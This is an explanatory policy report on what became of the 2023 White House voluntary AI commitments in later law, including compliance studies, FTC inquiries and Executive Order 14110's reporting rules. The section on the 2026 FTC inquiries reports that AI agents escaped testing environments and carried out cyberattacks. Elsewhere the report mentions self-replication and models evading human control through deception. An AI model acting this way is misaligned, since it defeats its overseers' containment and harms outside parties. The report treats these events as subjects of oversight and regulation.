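# What Became of the 2023 White House AI Commitments in Binding Law

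## The eight pledges of 2023 and how to tell when one has become law

In July 2023, seven American companies that develop generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models, guard them against theft, label AI-generated content and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. No statute required any of this, and the Biden administration presented the pledges as a stopgap until it could obtain binding rules. Since then, California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and several other governments have passed laws on many of the same subjects. It is still not obvious which pledges have become law, because a statute can cover the same subject as a pledge but require much less.

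Sixteen companies signed the pledges in three rounds, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, when the White House also disclosed that it had consulted twenty foreign governments while drafting the pledges. Apple signed last, which the White House announced on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*.

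### What the companies promised

The White House's three-page document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the original wording of the pledges and groups them under safety (1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). It describes some of the promised acts much more precisely than others.

Pledge 1 concerns red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. The companies promised both internal and external testing, with independent experts taking part, for all major public releases within the pledges' scope. They agreed to pay significant attention to five subjects:

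1. biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to making or using a weapon;
2. cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
3. the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, including the capacity to control physical equipment;
4. self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to make copies of itself;
5. societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

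The first item does not mention nuclear weapons, although later American instruments usually add them. The September signatories accepted the same five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", according to the text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*.

Pledge 1 is fairly definite about what to test for but much less definite about how to test. The law firm WilmerHale noted at the time, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, that the companies had agreed on no common tests or benchmarks. They also did not promise any particular response to a bad result, such as delaying a release. The timing is loose too. The White House announcement in September described testing before release, while the numbered pledge only connects the testing regime with public releases.

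In pledge 2, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They firmly committed only to establishing or joining a forum for this purpose, so a company that joined one and contributed nothing would arguably have kept the pledge.

Pledge 3 covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Their theft matters because anyone who copies them can run the model. Signatories promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". An auditor could check for these measures, but each company sets its own standard of protection, because the insider programme should match whatever the company does for its most valuable trade secrets. The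 pledge covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so a developer that plans to publish its weights has to guard them until it does.

Pledge 4 is the easiest to verify. The companies agreed to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include those systems in their existing bug bounty programmes.

Pledge 5 deals with AI-generated audio and images. Signatories would develop a watermark (a signal hidden in the content itself), provenance data (attached information about the content's origin), or both, along with a tool for checking whether a given item came from their system. Several things fall outside this promise:

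- Text is not covered at all.
- Content that people can readily tell from reality is exempt, and so is content designed to be recognisable as a company's AI output, such as the default voice of an assistant.
- The mark has to identify the service or model but need not identify the user.
- The promise reaches only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermarking method, and there is no deadline for developing one.

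Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, already defined watermarking more broadly, including marks embedded in text (Federal Register, 2023).

In Pledge 6, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new release within scope. The report would cover the safety evaluations conducted, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if they judged disclosure irresponsible, and the White House set no minimum level of detail.

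The remaining two pledges are vague, and neither includes a sum of money or a date. In pledge 7 the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. In pledge 8 they agree to support AI work on problems like climate change and early cancer detection, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

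One study suggests that this looseness makes the pledges hard to apply consistently. Wang and colleagues broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the White House text. Pledge 6 yielded seven indicators and pledge 4 only two. Two of the researchers independently judged every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76%. They named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements and pledge 7 as the clearest example, questioning what would count as a satisfactory advance in privacy. If two careful readers with a shared rubric disagree on a quarter of the judgments, a court would struggle to enforce the same sentences, and any legislature that wanted to enact them would have had to rewrite them first.

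### Which models the pledges cover

A scope clause also limits any July pledge that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so on the day of signing these pledges did not apply to any product that people could use. The clause affects pledges 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which refer to models or systems in scope. Pledges 2, 7 and 8 are mostly about a company's general conduct.

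It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or moves with the industry. If it means July 2023, the pledges cover nearly every leading model released since then, but if it moves, a company in second place could keep releasing models without the pledges ever applying to them. The September text instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. That makes sense for firms well behind the leaders, because their next flagship would count whether or not it beat GPT-4. It still leaves out any smaller model a company sells alongside its flagship.

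Lawmakers mostly chose another approach, the training compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The order also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need nearly twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

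California adopted the same figure in SB 53, its 2025 statute on the most advanced models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. The California legislature told the state's Department of Technology to weigh that kind of predictability when it reviews the statute's definitions, along with whether outsiders can verify who is covered, and "overall more powerful" meets both criteria poorly.

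### A first step, and an end date

In the preface to the July document, the White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would be necessary. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, said the administration would press Congress for the authority to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring", according to WilmerHale. The September text has no such preface, but the accompanying White House announcement described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action".

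The second passage, an expiry clause, appears in both texts. The companies "intend" the pledges to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force.

The clause records an intention, which is weaker than a promise. It leaves open whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a European law ended a pledge made in Washington. Nobody has the job of announcing that a pledge has lapsed, and it is unclear whether the eight expire one at a time or together. The most consequential word is probably "issues", because a regulation can cover the same issue as a pledge while imposing a lighter obligation, and on the plain wording that would be enough to end the pledge.

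Later events only partly clear this up. The administration evidently did not think its executive order had displaced the pledges, since it signed up Apple nine months after issuing the order. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the pledges either. In March 2025, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reported that Anthropic had taken the 2023 pledges off its site, and that its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Because there is no procedure for ending a pledge, outsiders have little evidence beyond such statements of whether one still applies.

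### Soft law and binding law

Lawyers call instruments like the 2023 pledges soft law. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) summarises the work of the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who defines soft law programmes as those that set "substantive expectations" governments cannot directly enforce. He counted 634 of them in AI, about 95% dating from 2015 to 2019. By contrast, a court or regulator can enforce binding law, which applies to everyone within its terms whether or not they agreed to it.

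Soft law can supply the words that legislators later use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the EU AI Act, whose definition of an AI system came from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that issues non-binding principles. But a law can adopt the wording of a voluntary document without making its commitments binding, and it is easy to confuse the two.

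The verb in a document is also a poor guide to whether a provision is law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) coded the provisions of 101 governance instruments and found 94 "must" requirements, most of them outside hard law. It treats a "should" as enforceable soft law if the issuing body has enforcement powers and as a recommendation if it does not. In the preface to the July 2023 text, the White House wrote three times that companies "have a duty" to do something, but none of these was a legal duty.

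The one serious argument that the pledges had legal force from the start is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could enforce them. A lawyer at the firm Kelley Drye made this argument shortly after the announcement, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. The FTC can act against businesses that break promises to consumers, and it has done so against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. State authorities have nearly identical powers. The vagueness of the pledges would not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves with an ordinary consumer. There is little doubt about the underlying authority, and in 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement applying the ban on deceptive conduct to what AI companies tell consumers about their systems.

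Still, the violation in such an FTC case is the misleading statement. A company that never signed the pledges, or that openly withdrew, could skip red-teaming without deceiving anyone. The possibility of FTC action therefore does not by itself create a legal duty to do what a pledge describes.

### Four questions and three outcomes

Deciding what became of a pledge in a given law requires checking who must do what, who receives the result, what the penalty for a breach is, and whether the rule is in force.

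Coverage comes first because the pledges covered sixteen named signatories, while a statute may cover only developers above some threshold of compute or revenue, including firms that never signed anything. The recipient matters because information can go to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to nobody. Under SB 53, developers publish some documents on their websites but send summaries of risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those summaries are exempt from public records requests. Cost matters because a rule without a penalty is only an exhortation, and the penalty can change during drafting. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Being in force matters because a signed law may not apply for years, and a new president can revoke a binding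 order.

This report assigns each pledge one of three outcomes under each law. A *duty to act* legally requires a company to do what was pledged, such as testing a model. A *duty to disclose* legally requires a company to report or publish what it does about a matter, but doesn't require it to do anything in particular. Everything else is *no duty*, including recommendations, codes that a company may ignore without consequence, and laws that are not in force.

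### An example: securing the weights

For pledge 3, a rule requiring developers to secure their model weights would differ from one requiring them to publish how they secure them. A developer that kept its weights on an ordinary office server that hundreds of employees could open, and published an accurate description of this arrangement, would breach the first rule but comply with the second. One that protected its weights very well but published nothing would breach only the second.

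Real statutes come close to both versions. SB 53 applies its fullest duties to large frontier developers, those with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and describes how they secure unreleased weights. Article 55 of the EU AI Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

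| | Pledge 3 | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The signatories | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Who receives the result | Nobody | The public, apart from redactions | The European Commission, where it assesses compliance |
| What a breach costs | No penalty attached | A civil penalty of up to $1 million | Fines, under a separate article |
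| In force | Never law | From January 2026 | From August 2025 |
| Outcome | No duty | Duty to disclose | Duty to act |

California also requires a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. A developer that wrote that only twenty engineers could access its weights and then let everybody in would be breaking the law. Developers also may not make materially false statements about their compliance. The published practices are therefore enforceable, but the developer chooses them and can revise them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may also redact details where cybersecurity requires. Because the statute sets no level of protection, its requirement is best classed as a duty to disclose, with an added duty to follow the published framework.

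Anthropic, for example, maintains two separate documents, only one of which the law requires. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary, may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

The European duty is also vague, since "adequate" is hardly more exact than the "appropriately secure environment" of pledge 3. But the provider no longer decides alone whether its security is good enough. It may rely on an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European standard, it must satisfy the Commission that its alternative measures are adequate, and accurately disclosing poor security would not be enough.

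The classification therefore records what kind of obligation a law creates and is a poor guide to how strict the law is. A detailed disclosure rule with heavy fines may well change behaviour more than a vague duty to act that nobody enforces. The distinction still matters, partly because of the expiry clause. SB 53 plainly deals with the security of unreleased weights, so a signatory could argue that a regulation on "substantially the same issues" is now in force and that pledge 3 has lapsed. In California, a legal duty to describe how it secures its weights, and to do what it has described, would then have replaced its voluntary promise to secure them.

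## How well companies kept the pledges while they were voluntary

The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept the pledges, and only pledge 6 required them to publish anything about their conduct. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outsiders reading what the companies chose to disclose. The most thorough study, by Wang and colleagues, scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public disclosures up to 31 December 2024. The average company met just over half of the indicators.

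### Scores by company

The researchers gathered each company's blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and safety policies, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They accepted only material the company had published, so they ignored leaks and press reports. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
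|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

These scores come from the version of the paper published in conference proceedings in October 2025. Its results section gives an average of 53.3% and its abstract gives 54%, while a preprint from that August gave 52.3%. The sixteen scores in the table average 52.5%, but the differences are too small to matter.

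The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Early signatories also did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. These two patterns are hard to separate because every July signatory except Inflection was a forum member. Inflection scored only 37%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. Apple scored very low partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

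### Scores by pledge

The longer preprint by Wang and colleagues breaks down each company's score by pledge. The pledge scores add up to the total in the conference paper for every company except Salesforce, for which the preprint's total is one indicator lower.

| Pledge | Average score | Companies at 0% | Companies at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 2. Information sharing | 50% | 0 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
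| 3. Security of model weights | 17% | 11 | None |
| 4. Bounties for outside reports | 34% | 8 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance data | 92% | 1 | 14 companies |
| 6. Public reporting | 64% | 0 | Anthropic |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 | Google |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 | None |

Companies did worst on Pledge 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the pledge's three indicators, Amazon and Google met one each, and the other eleven companies met none. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The conference version gives the average for this pledge as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because the company scores listed here average 17%.

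The 92% average for pledge 5 is inflated by the eight of the sixteen companies that made no audio or image models. All eight got full marks, in many cases because they had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, helped by an existing industry standard for provenance data, although Apple, one of the eight, scored zero.

The study was inconsistent in scoring companies on pledges that hardly applied to them. A company with nothing to watermark could earn full marks on watermarking. But signatories that largely do not develop models scored zero on pledge 3, protecting model weights, even though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pledge made little sense for them. The 17% figure therefore probably makes companies with valuable weights look worse than they were, although Meta and Nvidia, which do develop models, also scored zero.

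Pledge 2 contained one firm commitment, to establish or join a forum. All sixteen companies met it just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with government, because their agreements with the institute gave it direct access to their models.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

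### How Adobe scored zero on red-teaming

The first indicator under pledge 1 is whether a company conducts internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". The researchers found an Adobe post describing internal red-teaming of Firefly, its image generator, but Adobe got no point because the post didn't make clear which risks the testers had looked at.

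Adobe also ran a bug bounty and worked with outside security researchers. Wang and colleagues did not count this as an organised programme of external red-teaming, so Adobe missed the second indicator as well. They found no evidence that its testing covered all the risks listed in the pledge, which was the third indicator. Adobe therefore scored 0% on red-teaming, although it publicly stated that it red-teamed its main model.

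The two scorers had to give a source and a quotation for each judgment, and the whole team settled any disagreement. This makes the scoring careful, but a zero means only that the team found too little public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have reasonable grounds for withholding details about pledge 3, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief.

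Pledge 6 is the fairest test because publishing is what the companies promised to do. A score of zero on it comes close to showing that a company broke the pledge, provided its model was powerful enough for the pledge to cover. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without first establishing that it met this condition.

A point also doesn't prove that a company behaved well, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was doing something else that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also doesn't compare companies with what they would have done without the pledges, so OpenAI might have scored the same 83% if it had never signed.

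### What other reviewers and the companies reported

The study, which excluded press reporting, gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. But a year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of its GPT-4o model through in one week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

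In the same article, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. He said those of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI and Microsoft 100% on pledge 4. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the intervening months, but the two assessments are compatible even if it didn't, because Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems arguably complies with it.

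He also said Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, which pledge 1 names. Meta confirmed it ran no specific test for this, but said it assessed its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. This is probably the clearest documented gap between a pledge and a company's practice, and it became public because a journalist asked.

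The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tried asking companies more systematically. On 18 December 2024 it began writing to those that had signed the White House pledges, a separate accord on AI in elections, or both. It asked each company to list the specific actions it had taken, preferably pledge by pledge, for a review the center planned to publish in February 2025.

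Google answered in that format on 17 January. Some of its answers were concrete, and on watermarking it had exceeded its pledge by extending its SynthID tool to text. Others were beside the point. Under information sharing, it listed its contributions to a public research programme, its signature on another set of voluntary commitments and its work on industry guidance and benchmarks. Under pledge 3, it wrote that it trained and stored its models on its own infrastructure under its own security framework, but did not mention an insider threat programme or limits on who could access the model weights.

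Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon with a general statement. She described extensive in-house testing of the company's new Nova models, work with other firms on red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and invisible watermarks in Amazon's image and video generators. Her passage on security was about encrypting customers' data and did not mention model weights.

The correspondence also offers some evidence of whether companies meant to keep the pledges under a new president. The Center wrote six weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and Amazon replied eight days after he took office and rescinded Executive Order 14110. Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Google, replying three days before the inauguration, said that it had continued to build on its earlier work. Both statements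 describe what the company had been doing, without withdrawing the pledges or promising to continue. Anthropic went further in March 2025, saying that it still intended to honour the pledges.

Companies' accounts of their own compliance need checking. Wang and colleagues found that Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models, which is public reporting rather than information sharing. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered AI systems.

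### How deception law can bind a company to a promise

The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as the Kelley Drye lawyer argued. Under the agency's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

If a signatory told the public that it red-teams every major release for the five subjects in pledge 1, then released a model without testing for self-replication, the FTC would have to show that the statement was misleading and that it mattered to customers. Showing that it was misleading is fairly easy when the claim is that specific. A hospital choosing a model might well care about safety testing, but it seems less likely that many people choose a chatbot because of how its maker guards the weights. Pledge 2 would also be difficult to enforce, because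 a company that promised only to "work toward" sharing information can nearly always point to some work.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and sometimes to adopt particular practices, and can seek civil penalties if the company later violates that order. A voluntary promise could become binding this way, but only on the company that made it and only after that company was caught breaking it.

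The study's scores would not be enough to start such a case, because a lack of public evidence does not show that a company broke its word. But the FTC, unlike academics and journalists, can compel a company to hand over internal documents.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiries

The FTC is now using that power. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents in which their AI agents escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

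On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, a person familiar with the matter told Maria Curi (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

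There is no public sign that these inquiries rely on the 2023 pledges, and the press reports do not mention the pledges. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, in which the FTC compares what a company told customers with what it did. But even if a company promised nothing, the FTC can act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs.

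The pledges also do not cover the reported incidents well. Pledge 1 commits companies to testing their models, but these models escaped during testing, and none of the eight pledges commits companies to keeping a model contained during a test. The "appropriately secure environment" in pledge 3 is meant to prevent theft or leaks of the weights, and an agent can attack an outside website while its weights stay in that environment.

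If the FTC brings a deception case, it will probably find what the companies have published since 2023 more useful than the pledges themselves. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects the agency to look at incident logs and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These contain specific claims about products, which are much easier to prove false than a general pledge. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a similar theory under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

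## Executive Order 14110 and mandatory reports to the Commerce Department

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, about three months after the first seven companies made their pledges. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on their own work, but section 4.2 applied to private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. This turned parts of pledges 1, 2 and 3 into legal duties to disclose. The order did not require any developer to test a model or secure its weights.

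### The Defense Production Act

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if a statute grants that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The act gives the president broad powers to shape domestic industry to supply what national defence requires (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023).

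Three of the act's original seven titles remain, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of their other orders. Title III pays for new industrial capacity through subsidies, loans and purchases. Title VII contains other powers, including one to gather information.

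The order did not specify which provision it relied on, but Commerce later cited the act's information power, section 4555 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under that section, the president may obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must define an inquiry's scope and purpose before it starts and make sure that no government agency already has adequate data.

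Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent. Courts can also order a company to comply.

This legal basis largely explains why the order turned pledges into reporting duties. Section 4555 lets the government require a developer to disclose how it protects its model weights, but not order it to improve that protection. Title I might have supported stronger measures, such as reserving scarce chips for developers that met licensing conditions, but the Institute for Law & AI called this "an unprecedentedly aggressive use" of the title and thought it unlikely. Without new legislation, reporting was the legally safest duty the government could impose.

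### The three reports

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them. The definition, in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), covers models that:

- learn from broad data, generally without human labelling;
- have at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights);
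- work across a wide range of contexts;
- perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Pledge 1 did not mention the last of these. A model could meet the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against dangerous uses.

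These companies had to give the government three kinds of information on an ongoing basis.

| What the company had to report | Closest pledge | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated threats | Pledge 3, for the protection only | No pledge had promised advance notice of training |
| Who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cyber security around them | Pledge 3 | A promise to secure the weights became a duty to describe their security |
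| Red-team results, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives | Pledge 1, with parts of 2 and 6 | A promise to test became a duty to hand over test results |

Under the order, a developer with no limits on access to its weights and no insider threat programme could comply by reporting that it had neither. Similarly, until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none would have had no results to report. The order directed NIST to write guidelines to help developers carry out such tests, but did not oblige developers to follow them.

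The order went further than the pledges in one respect. It required companies to report planned training runs to the government before there was any model to test, while the pledges on testing and public reporting concern models that companies release.

The reports would also have given the government information about how companies kept pledge 3, which the companies had disclosed very little about. The risk of helping thieves is a reason not to publish security arrangements, but a much weaker reason not to describe them to the government in confidence.

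### Which parts of pledge 1 survived

The order's interim list of areas to test, which applied until NIST produced its guidance, repeated four of the five areas in pledge 1 in similar words.

| Pledge 1 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biological weapons, when acquired or used by non-state actors |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | The same |
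| Tool use and system interaction, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" |
| Self-replication | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Absent |

Chemical and radiological weapons disappeared from the list of test subjects, although they remained in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Bias also dropped off the list, but NIST's guidance could in principle have brought it back into the reports, because the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs". However, Commerce would have struggled to justify asking about bias under a statute on defence supply, and did not mention it when later explaining which test results it needed.

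Section 4.2 also contained nothing on bug bounties, the subject of pledge 4.

### The compute thresholds

The order used computing power to determine who had to report. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with machines connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

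The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small specialised model could still help someone design a pathogen. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Commerce proposed keeping the main 10^26 threshold, which California later adopted, and planned a separate survey for biological models. It would have raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some of them. It would also have dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, bringing in clusters spread across several sites.

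The proposal also specified how to count operations. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and Commerce would have counted each such step as two operations. Otherwise a developer could have counted each step as one operation and reported a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 0.8 × 10^26, just below the threshold.

In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also said that 10^26 operations was more than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Like the July 2023 pledges, the order therefore applied to almost no existing models at first. For model developers, it mainly covered plans.

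Industry advocates opposed the compulsory reporting, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). In her brief *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student and fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called the thresholds artificial. She argued that they and the disclosure rules would slow American developers in their competition with China.

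Commerce's own estimate suggests that the reporting requirement would have a small effect. The agency expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The agency had an interest in a low figure, and Mehra expected companies to need new compliance systems and specialised staff. But she acknowledged that specific costs were not readily available, and developers could keep training while they answered questions because the proposal did not require them to wait for approval.

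### The January 2024 survey and the proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. On 26 January its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The order had bound only the Secretary of Commerce until this survey placed a duty on companies, whether or not they had signed the pledges.

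Commerce announced on social media that it had begun requiring companies to report vital information, especially safety test results. The department had released no further details by the time the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memo some months later.

A single survey could not provide the ongoing reports the order demanded, so Commerce published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release from two days earlier, called the January exercise a "pilot survey". The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

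Under the proposal, a company would email Commerce every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, American organisations and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It could also have covered universities and non-profit research centres.

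Commerce's questions had to cover the order's three subjects, but the draft rule added a fourth category for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. In the notice, Commerce attributed this category to section 4.2 of the order, which lists only the first three. The extra category would have let officials ask about almost anything related to safety, including the societal risks missing from the interim list.

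Everything a company submitted would have been confidential. Under section 4555, the government cannot publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence, and an official who wilfully discloses it faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. The order did not require companies to publish their test results, so pledge 6 remained voluntary.

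### What one developer would have filed

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect, and a developer planned to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 August. The developer was building a new cluster for the run, with a theoretical maximum of 2 × 10^20 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 43 days and end in mid-September.

The developer's first notice is due on 15 April and covers plans up to 15 October, so it has to include both the run and the cluster. If Commerce's questions arrive on 1 May, the answers are due by 31 May. In them, the developer describes the planned training, how it will protect the training process, and who will own the weights and how they will be guarded, but it has no red-team results to send because the model doesn't exist yet.

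If the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days from Commerce's notification to submit a corrected version. If they are complete but unclear, it has seven days to answer follow-up questions, although it can ask for more time.

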